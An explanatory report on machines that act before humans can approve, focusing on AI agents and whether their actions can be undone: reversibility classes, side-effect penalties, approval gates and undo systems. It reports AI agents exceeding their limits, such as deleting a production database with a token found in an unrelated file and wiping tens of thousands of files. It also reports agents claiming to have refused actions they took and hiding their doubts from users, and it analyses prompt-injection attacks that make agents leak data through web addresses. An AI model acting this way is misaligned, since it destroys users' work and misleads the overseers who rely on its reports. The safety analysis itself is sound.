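Outside war, people already accept machines that can kill someone by mistake before anyone can intervene. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. The US road safety regulator attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, which many of the victims would otherwise have survived. Most of the passengers who died this way were children. The regulator estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives in the US by 2017.

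Premise 5 would forbid airbags, because a death caused by an airbag is irreversible. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and a driver cannot approve an airbag in the middle of a crash. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general rule about machines. Its defenders could restrict it to weapons, but they would need to explain how weapons differ, and the irreversibility of death cannot be the explanation because airbags can also kill.

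Automatic emergency braking raises the same issue in a milder form. The car brakes hard if its sensors predict a collision and the driver does not react. If the sensors are wrong, the car may stop suddenly and the vehicle behind may hit it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that cars with this feature run into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it. A driver can usually override a mistake by pressing the accelerator, but not always in time.

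A driverless car makes decisions like these throughout a journey. The robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). At that rate, requiring a person to approve each manoeuvre would make the roads more dangerous, even if it were practical.

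Even a very large record of safe driving provides much less evidence about irreversible harm than about reversible harm, because deaths are rarer than injuries. American road deaths run at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three. The figure may be different for the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, but it would still be small.

There is far less evidence about missile defences than about robotaxis. Patriot's two mistakes in eleven engagements are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an underlying error rate of about 2% to 52%. Armed forces can gather more evidence from tests and simulations, but an enemy will look for situations that the testers did not think of. Robotaxis have to handle other road users who make mistakes and break rules, but very few of those people are trying to cause a crash.

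The purpose of the machine also matters. An airbag is meant to protect the person it might kill, and a driverless car is not meant to hurt anyone. A weapon designed to find and attack soldiers kills people when it works properly. But Phalanx and Trophy are protective, and they normally destroy missiles or rockets. Sauer suggests that a treaty could reasonably exempt defences whose sole purpose is to protect human life by shooting at incoming munitions. A distinction based on purpose would therefore group some weapons with airbags.

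It would leave out weapons that target people, and for these the argument from speed is also weak. Scharre points out that people on foot move slowly compared with missiles, so asking for approval adds little delay that matters. In the formula above, *d* is close to zero, so even a slightly higher rate of mistakes makes asking the better choice. Heyns reports a related argument from supporters of military robots, that a robot has no life of its own to protect and so can hold its fire and "shoot second". If that is right, it can usually wait for a person's approval too.

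Lethal engagement also differs in who bears the risk. Most passengers in a car with airbags have chosen to travel in it, and the airbags make them safer on average. A pedestrian has not chosen to share the street with a driverless car but benefits if it hits fewer people than a human driver would. The passengers on Flight 655 gained nothing from the ship's defences and did not know they were near a battle.

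Civilian machines are also easier to withdraw when they start to go wrong. In November 2026, according to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said nobody had been hurt. Passengers could take another route or another car. A naval commander who suspects a fault in the ship's missile defences during an attack has a much harder choice, because switching them off might get the crew killed.

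## Can AI agents' actions be sorted by whether they can be undone?

AI agents raise the same question as defensive software, because they often act faster than their users can review. In a few minutes, an agent tidying up a project might read 50 files, delete ten of them, update a database, pay an invoice and email a client. A user who had to approve every step would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. If software could identify which steps people can undo, it could let the agent take those freely and require the user's approval for the rest.

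Sorting actions is harder for agents than for a product like Microsoft Defender, which chooses from a short list. An agent can do anything its tools allow, and the same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on its instructions. For example, a database tool might look up one customer's record or delete every record.

### Five classes

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore sort actions into five classes and suggest a rule for each.

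| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Save a change to a code repository | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand |
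| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Send a document to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have permission to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything the agent did might meet the first requirement, but it can't meet the other two.

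If an action has several effects, the worst one decides its class. An action that the software does not recognise counts as R4.

R1 is stricter than Premise 2 about who makes the repair, since Premise 2 allows a repair by anyone who is available and willing. But R1 sets no deadline for the repair. Suppose an agent overwrites a formula in a payroll spreadsheet. The company can restore yesterday's copy in a second, but if nobody checks the spreadsheet until payday, it will pay 300 people the wrong amount. Waghmare and Sufi accept that people can suffer serious harm before a repair.

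### Three mistakes with one spreadsheet

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old material, and it mishandles a budget spreadsheet that she still needs.

In the mildest case, the agent deletes the spreadsheet from her private folder. If the software first saved a copy and confirmed that it exists, the deletion is R1, because she can put the file back and no outsider has noticed anything. Without a copy, the same deletion is R4, so the class depends on what happened before the agent acted. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action whose backup fails returns to its original class, so the agent would have to stop.

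Now suppose the spreadsheet was in a folder her whole team shares. The storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, but only an administrator can restore them. This deletion is R3 because she needs somebody else's help. Even if she could restore the file herself, a colleague might have noticed it was missing and spent the afternoon building a replacement with the same name. Restoring the old file could then wipe out the new one.

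In the third case, the agent emails the spreadsheet to a supplier whose name resembles a colleague's. Her files are unchanged, and she can ask the supplier to delete the message, but she cannot make the supplier forget what her company can pay. This mistake is R4, and a backup would not change that. A rule based only on whether her files survived would rank it as the least serious of the three.

R4 also covers trivial disclosures. Emailing a caterer the number of lunch guests gives information to an outsider, so it falls in the same class as leaking the budget. Users want agents to write to people, so they would have to authorise many R4 actions in advance, for example by listing who the agent may contact and what it may send them.

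### Is a sent email irreversible?

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, put it in the same group as deleting data and moving money, because the recipients have read it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each action's reversibility from 0 to 1 and give 0 to any side effect on the outside world. But Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction.

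Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further step, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can produce an acceptable result. *Irreversible* actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much.

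Their classification of email makes sense for the problem they study, which is a user who changes her mind while the agent is working. If she moves a dinner outdoors after the invitations have gone out, a second email fixes nearly everything, but it could not undo the disclosure if the agent had sent her budget to a supplier. The correct class for "send an email" therefore depends on the recipient, the contents and what turned out to be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi let an action's class vary with its details, but they do not allow anyone to move a disclosure out of R4, which is sensible for confidential files but excessive for dinner invitations.

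Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better planner cannot unsend an email, so the only way to lower the cost of changing course is to give the agent different tools or have it take the irreversible steps last. They measure how flexible a task is with a *reversibility ratio*:

reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all the tools available

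For an agent that can read files, create files, send emails and make payments, the ratio is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, because emails and payments are hard to undo. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least half of the agent's actions, on average, will be costly or impossible to undo. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it reads 98 files and sends two emails, two of its 100 actions are hard to undo, but the formula gives 50.

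They also ran 1,008 trials in which an agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools, and its instructions changed partway through. A selective method went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, compensated for it and continued from there. An AI judge gave its results an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for a method that undid what it could and started again. The selective method discarded 0.78 completed steps per trial, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Knowing the class of each action can therefore save a lot of work after a change of plan, at least when every tool has been labelled correctly.

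### How good are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 collections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 (62.1%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (21.5% of all the tools) in R4, the irreversible class. The three classes in between hold the other 88, only 31 of which are restorable. If these labels are about right, agents allowed to take restorable actions could do little more than agents allowed only to read.

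The protocol also lets developers mark their own tools as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi found such markings for 481 of the tools and translated them into the five classes. The results differed from Waghmare and Sufi's own labels for 118 tools, about one in four. The developers' markings were more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. Developers had marked ten tools as read-only that Waghmare and Sufi considered irreversible.

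For 61 tools, the two sets of labels disagree about whether the agent has to ask first. An operator who relied on the developers' markings would let through 20 tools that Waghmare and Sufi would stop, and would stop 41 that they would let through. The markings can't express compensation, so they never matched Waghmare and Sufi's labels on an R2 tool. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that also found the markings common but too coarse.

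Neither set of labels is known to be correct. To check their own labels, Waghmare and Sufi drew a sample of 150 tools, and Sufi rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. This was a weak check, because Sufi is one of the two people behind the scheme, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings that an AI had suggested. The AI also made mistakes, such as proposing R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

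Sufi's ratings matched 58 of 68 labels (85%) in the two extreme classes, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 (21%) in the middle three. The sample deliberately included a large share of tools from the middle classes. If the match rates for each class held across the whole list, the overall rate would be about 74%. The disagreement was worst over R1, the class that is supposed to let an agent change things without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

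One reason for the disagreement is that a repair can work in one situation and fail in another. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, code, databases and browsers. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

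In a code repository, a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, so the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check for full restoration would have passed.

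Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. A single reversibility label for "close a tab" will therefore be too strict for some users and too lenient for others. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they show how a repair can fail but not how often.

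### Would the classes stop the right actions?

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out when an approval gate based on their classes would have interrupted an agent. They used recordings of 2,158 earlier runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on tasks such as changing flights and handling shop orders. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attacks succeeded 47 times, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried out the attack.

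Their gate would have required confirmation before all 29 attacks. A simpler rule, which requires confirmation before any action that changes something, would have caught 18. The other 11 all involved visits to websites. An agent can put private data into the web address it requests, so a visit that looks like reading can also send information out. Once the agent has read any data, the gate therefore treats a visit to an unapproved website as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. The improvement came from checking for leaks, not from considering whether a file could be restored.

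The gate would also have interrupted users about as often as the simpler rule. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 questions, or roughly one for every five actions, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a question. Saving copies of files beforehand, so that edits to them could count as R1, would have removed one of the 1,904 questions.

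This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes reversibility will let agents work undisturbed, but the choice of tasks partly explains it. Airline, retail and telecom customer service produced 1,819 of the questions, and agents in those jobs mostly look things up or change a customer's booking, order or account. A programming agent that mostly edits files would probably gain much more from R1.

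The exercise was also hypothetical. The recorded agents did not stop, so nobody knows how users would have answered or what the agents would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi say their evidence does not show a reduction in real harm, and warn against treating 29 out of 29 as a general rate of preventing attacks.

### Penalising an agent for closing off options

People have to write these labels and keep them up to date as tools change. An older line of research tries to make the agent calculate what it is about to put out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. If such an agent earns a reward for crossing a room quickly, it will walk straight through a vase in its path unless breaking the vase costs it something. Nobody can list every object in the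 world that an agent should leave intact, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the agent won't break a vase to save a second, but it will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

An obvious choice for *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that the penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. An agent that has broken one vase would have no reason to spare the next 99. *Relative reachability* takes account of how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

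d = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states of the world, and |S| is their number. The current state is *sₜ*, and the baseline is *s′*. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The formula is the average, over every state *s*, of how much harder *s* is to reach from *sₜ* than from *s′*, counting states that are no harder to reach as zero.

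In a simple example, a computer has three files, each of which either exists or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The agent can delete files but cannot restore them, and the baseline is the state in which all three exist.

| What the agent does | States it can still reach | d |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Deletes one file | 4 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| Deletes two files | 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
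| Deletes all three | 1 | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 |

If the agent can restore files from a recycle bin, it can always get back to all eight states, so *d* is 0 whatever it deletes. Another version of the formula also penalises slow recovery, which fits the idea that reversibility is a matter of degree. This version multiplies reachability by 0.99 for every step needed, so a state ten steps away scores 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

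The example also shows that the formula counts states equally, regardless of how much people care about them. Deleting the first file adds 0.5 to the penalty and deleting the third adds only 0.125, even if the files are equally valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that matter, but then somebody has to say what matters, which is much of the work the method was meant to avoid. The formula also wouldn't penalize emailing the spreadsheet to a supplier, because all eight states of the computer would remain within reach. *d* would stay at 0 unless the states also described what outsiders know.

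The choice of baseline can make an agent behave strangely. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt, preventing a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

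Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing is sometimes a poor standard. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so any damage it does inside the car looks minor by comparison. A similar problem arises when an agent is halfway through moving a company's database.

In its exact form, the method works only in tiny simulated worlds, because it requires measuring how reachable every state is from every other. A computer with 30 files, each of which may or may not exist, has more than a billion possible states and more than a billion billion ordered pairs of states.

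A successor called *attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of other goals, and penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the idea to language-model agents by having several weaker overseers score each action against a cautious alternative. Kang and colleagues instead wrote down by hand how each tool's effects could be reversed, then blocked any action that scored below 0.8. Agents completed more tasks in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and the stronger models often did worse.

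### What agents are told to do

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance treats reversibility as a general priority, while Anthropic's instructions for its programming agent, Claude Code, are more specific and come close to Premise 2. According to an unofficial copy published as *Executing Actions with Care*, the model should weigh the "reversibility and blast radius" of each action. "Blast radius" means how far the damage could spread, which roughly corresponds to bounded harm. The agent may freely edit local files and run tests, but by default it should check with the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse or that affects shared systems. The stated reason is that a pause does little harm compared with what an unwanted action can do. Premise 1, however, assumes there is no time to pause.

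*Proceed Without Asking*, by the user elliotmilco, quotes and criticises a different instruction, which assumes that nobody is watching and that a question would hold up the work. Under this instruction, the agent should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes in the scope of the task. Both instructions allow an agent to take reversible actions alone, but they differ on how much is lost by asking, which was *d* in the earlier decision rule.

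In August 2026 Anthropic made a mode without routine approval prompts the default on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. Instead, a separate classifier checks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or "aimed outside your environment". The last category could include emailing the spreadsheet, even though that destroys nothing.

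The prompts had been a weak safeguard. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of them. A high rate is reasonable if nearly every action is harmless, but it also suggests that people were clicking without much thought. Vorwerck reports in *Running auto mode in production* that, in the company's internal tests, the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they approved each one by hand. The company was testing its own product, but the result is plausible given how people treat prompts. Unlike a fixed label, a classifier can take context into account. But an operator can only estimate what a classifier will let through, whereas they can read a list of labels in advance and see what the agent may do.

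### How often agents do things they cannot undo

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses from late 2025 and early 2026, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would need approval for one or two of them. At the rate of Waghmare and Sufi's gate, it would need approval for 43. Reviewing one or two requests a day would be quite practical, but users who received 43 would soon click "approve" by reflex.

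The low figure may not apply to other kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic also sampled individual actions, so one long session with hundreds of file edits counted for far more than a short one that ended with an email to a customer. Anthropic gives such an email as its example of an irreversible action. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

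About 80% of the actions came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. People appeared to be involved less often on harder tasks, with the share falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

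New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and that people can oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

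Watching an agent and interrupting it is a good substitute for prior approval mainly when the user can undo whatever the agent did before she noticed. A programmer who sees an agent make a bad edit can stop it and restore the file. A manager who sees an agent email the wrong supplier can stop it from sending a second message, but the first has already been sent.

### Can agents recognise these actions themselves?

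An agent that reliably recognised irreversible actions would need fewer labels and gates, but small models are poor at this. Kovalenko and Redchych gave a small open model an office assistant's tools and told it to confirm before any irreversible action. In one set of tests, it still deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. Training on good examples helped, but the model had partly learned to be careful with particular tool names. It lost much of that caution in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, and adding a description of each tool's effects helped only a little.

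Larger models have improved quickly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents would act on a false assumption. In one task, the agent has to cancel a flight for a customer named Sophia Silva. Its search displays one booking but reports two matches, so the agent might cancel the wrong woman's flight. Across 16 such tasks, 36 earlier models took the irreversible action in 54% of runs. When the search displayed both matches, that fell to 20%. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second match and then never took the irreversible action.

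The newest models' caution depended on a warning from the search tool. When the tool returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another, these models acted in at least 93% of runs. An agent can't be blamed for missing a record that its tools don't show, and a more capable model would not solve the problem. The tool's developer has to make it either show every match or check a detail such as the customer's street.

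Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action. Models that had held back now acted more often, as they should under Premise 2. But 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This defeats much of the purpose of being able to undo an action, because Sophia Silva's cancelled flight is only reversible if someone finds out before it leaves. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for R1 is to act and *then tell the user*, and these models mostly followed only the first half. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the newest models.

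Some agents also misreport what they did. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A user who read only the agent's final message would think there was nothing to undo, so the record of an agent's actions has to come from the tools.

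## Do undo and limits hold when agents act fast and at scale?

A rule that lets agents take reversible actions without human approval depends on the software that reverses those actions. Engineers designed most of that software for people, who make a few changes an hour, and for programs that make the same changes every time. An AI agent can make thousands of changes in a minute, and its user often can't predict which ones.

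### Four ways to undo a change

A *snapshot* is a copy of everything at one moment. Restoring it brings back lost data but discards every change made since. If a company takes a snapshot once a day and mistakes are equally likely at any hour, a restore loses 12 hours of work on average. Snapshots also expire. Railway, which hosts databases for other companies, keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. A customer who uses all three schedules and notices a mistake after ten days has to restore a weekly copy, which may be several days older than the mistake. After 89 days, no scheduled copy from before the mistake is left.

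Some databases also log every change between snapshots, so software can restore a snapshot and replay the log up to the second before the mistake. Railway offers this too. It warns that restoring one of its ordinary backups removes any newer backups. A customer who picks too old a date may therefore lose the copy they needed, although Railway keeps the storage that the restore replaced.

*Version history* records changes one by one, so people can often remove a bad change and keep the good ones that followed. Git, which most programmers use to track their code, keeps this kind of history.

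A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database either *commits* together or *aborts* together. To move £100 between two accounts, a bank's software subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the second step fails, the database aborts the transaction and the first step never takes effect. Aborting is the cleanest way to undo a change because nobody else has acted on it yet, but it works only before the commit. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each update before reporting back to the agent, so the rollback command they sent afterwards had nothing left to abort.

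*Compensating steps* undo work that no single database controls. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no hire car is available. It can cancel the hotel and then the flight. Computer scientists call such a sequence a *saga*, a term from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. The compensating steps run in reverse order because later bookings or changes may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has opened a customer account and placed an order on it must cancel the order before it closes the account.

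The longer a saga is, the more likely it is that undoing it will fail. If each compensating step works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a sequence of 20 works in full only 0.98^20 ≈ 67% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent leaves the job partly undone, which can be worse than not undoing it at all.

### Agents with their own undo systems

Several research groups have built these methods into AI agents. Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that writes a compensating action for each step during planning, then runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. An AI model writes the compensating actions, so a model that misinterprets a booking may also write the wrong action to cancel it.

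STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, relies more on measurement. It saves a checkpoint before each repair and afterwards scores how badly the service is doing. If the service is doing worse, a separate "undo agent" reverses the recorded steps, starting with the latest. For example, if a restart raises failed requests from 100 to 140 a minute, STRATUS undoes it. Its developers reported that it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test faults.

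That result is encouraging, because an agent that can safely undo a failed repair can risk trying several. But the protection covers only what the score measures, so a repair that cut failed requests by discarding half the customers' orders might look like an improvement.

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for steps that would undo an action before allowing it. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method did about as well, raising agents' scores in seven of the 18 combinations of model and type of work, compared with eight for POLAR. In further tests of one small model on airline bookings, POLAR raised the average score by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a version that refused almost every change raised it by 0.087. So the benefit may have come from stopping a weak agent from making changes rather than from identifying which changes people could reverse.

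POLAR also blocks ordinary requests. On shop tasks, it stopped one model 150 times from processing returns. It never runs the undo steps it finds, so it does not check that they would work.

### When someone has changed the file since

Waghmare and Sufi's tests with files and databases showed that restoring an earlier state can erase whatever a colleague has added since. They also tried a more cautious method, which restored the saved copy of a file only if nobody had changed the file after the agent did. In all eight tests with a later edit, this method left the file alone, which preserved the colleague's work but also left the agent's mistake in place.

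Undo was more precise in databases. If the agent had changed one row and a colleague had later changed another, the software reversed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. If the colleague had later changed the same row, the software left that row as it was. So undo works better when software tracks small pieces of data separately, because later changes are less likely to affect the same piece as the agent's.

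Leaving the file alone is sensible, but a person then has to sort it out, and this work builds up quickly. Suppose an agent wrongly edits 1,000 shared files in a minute, and each file has a 5% chance per hour of being edited by someone else. About 50 files need a person's attention after an hour, and about 710 after 24 hours (1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%).

In these tests, the colleague always finished before the software began the repair. In a busy folder, someone could save a file in the instant between the software's check and its restore, and still lose that work. This will happen more often as more agents share the folder.

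### The PocketOS database

News reports in 2026 described several agents deleting their users' work. These cases became news because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes, but they show how backups and permissions hold up outside a laboratory.

An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. It did this by sending Railway a single command, using an access token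 it had found in an unrelated file. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. But the token allowed deletion, which Crane did not know when he created it to manage web addresses. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command and says that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens, whereas Abdelwahab writes that it did, but that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious.

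The volume's backups disappeared along with it, so Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars they had booked through companies that now had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and it recovered the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion, and Tom's Hardware described it as apparently complete. So the deletion was reversible all along, but more than 30 hours afterwards Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. The recovery also fails the stricter test in Premise 2, because it came too late for Saturday's customers.

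Crane is the main source for the nine-second figure, the agent's instructions and the effects on customers. He also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Other Railway customers could not count on the same recovery. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a request on the company's support forum, came from a customer who had erased the contents of a database without deleting the volume around it. Railway replied that this was very different from the PocketOS case. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, another forum user, mycal2, found that every backup restored an empty database, because the data had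 vanished before Railway took the oldest one. Staff rebuilt the records from traces of the deleted data. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent's unnoticed mistake could make a set of backups useless in the same way.

### 48,000 files and a television series

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so nearly everything about the case depends on one person's account.

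According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test folder that contained 614 links to the original files. It mistook the links for ordinary folders, followed them while clearing up, and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which should have been deleted. So the computer did not enforce the developer's instruction to leave the originals alone.

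Version history can undo a bad edit only if the history itself survives. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. The developer used Git, but its history was on the same computer, and the agent damaged that too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The article notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

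The third case probably did not involve an agent. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeats a claim that unnamed sources made to the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet: a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge*, and the agent had deleted the edit, which represented hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical failure. It then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's denial that an agent was responsible. Nobody has published evidence that there was an agent, or of what access it had.

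The backup failed, regardless of who deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports that the premiere has slipped to 2027. A new edit would restore the function of the lost one by giving TV4 a series to broadcast. Whether that makes the deletion reversible depends on how much time and effort recovery can take.

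Attempts to repair a mistake can also go wrong. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent had wiped a developer's home directory while trying to undo an error. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* described a similar loss during a test of deletion safeguards. Abdelwahab thinks this is a general weakness, because agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. People sometimes make mistakes worse too, but usually more slowly.

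### Which limits would have helped?

The two cases that did reportedly involve agents make it possible to compare different limits.

| Limit | PocketOS's database | The developer's files |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Yes, with a token that covered only web addresses | Yes, if the agent could read the originals but not change them |
| Separate test environment | Only if it had its own tokens | No, because links led out of it |
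| Limit on speed | No, because one command did all the damage | Partly |
| Limit on total actions | No, for the same reason | Mostly |
| Spending limit | No | No |
| Delay before deletion takes effect | Yes | Yes |

The agent deleted about 540 files a second on the developer's computer. A limit of ten a second would have cut the losses to about 1,000 files in the same 103 seconds, but the 7,300 deletions the developer wanted would have taken 12 minutes. A total limit of 7,500 would have stopped the agent after 14 seconds and saved at least 40,700 of the original files. To set that limit, the developer would have needed to know roughly how many files the job should delete, which is easy for a routine job but much harder for a new one.

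Narrow permissions work better because they don't depend on anyone noticing or counting. According to Abdelwahab, a Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. But even a project token can be too broad if the job is to edit a web address and the token can also delete the project's database. Ideally, permissions should limit which actions an agent can take as well as where it can take them.

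Railway now also allows 48 hours to undo deletion commands sent by programs, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Abdelwahab says the aim is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This is a good rule, though 48 hours is not very long. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, and a company that shut for the weekend could have missed it.

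Crane argues that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard, and his agent's behaviour supports him. He wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" stops a careless person, but an agent can type the word itself. Prisma's database tools block the most destructive commands from an AI agent until a human consents. This helps as long as the software can recognise an agent.

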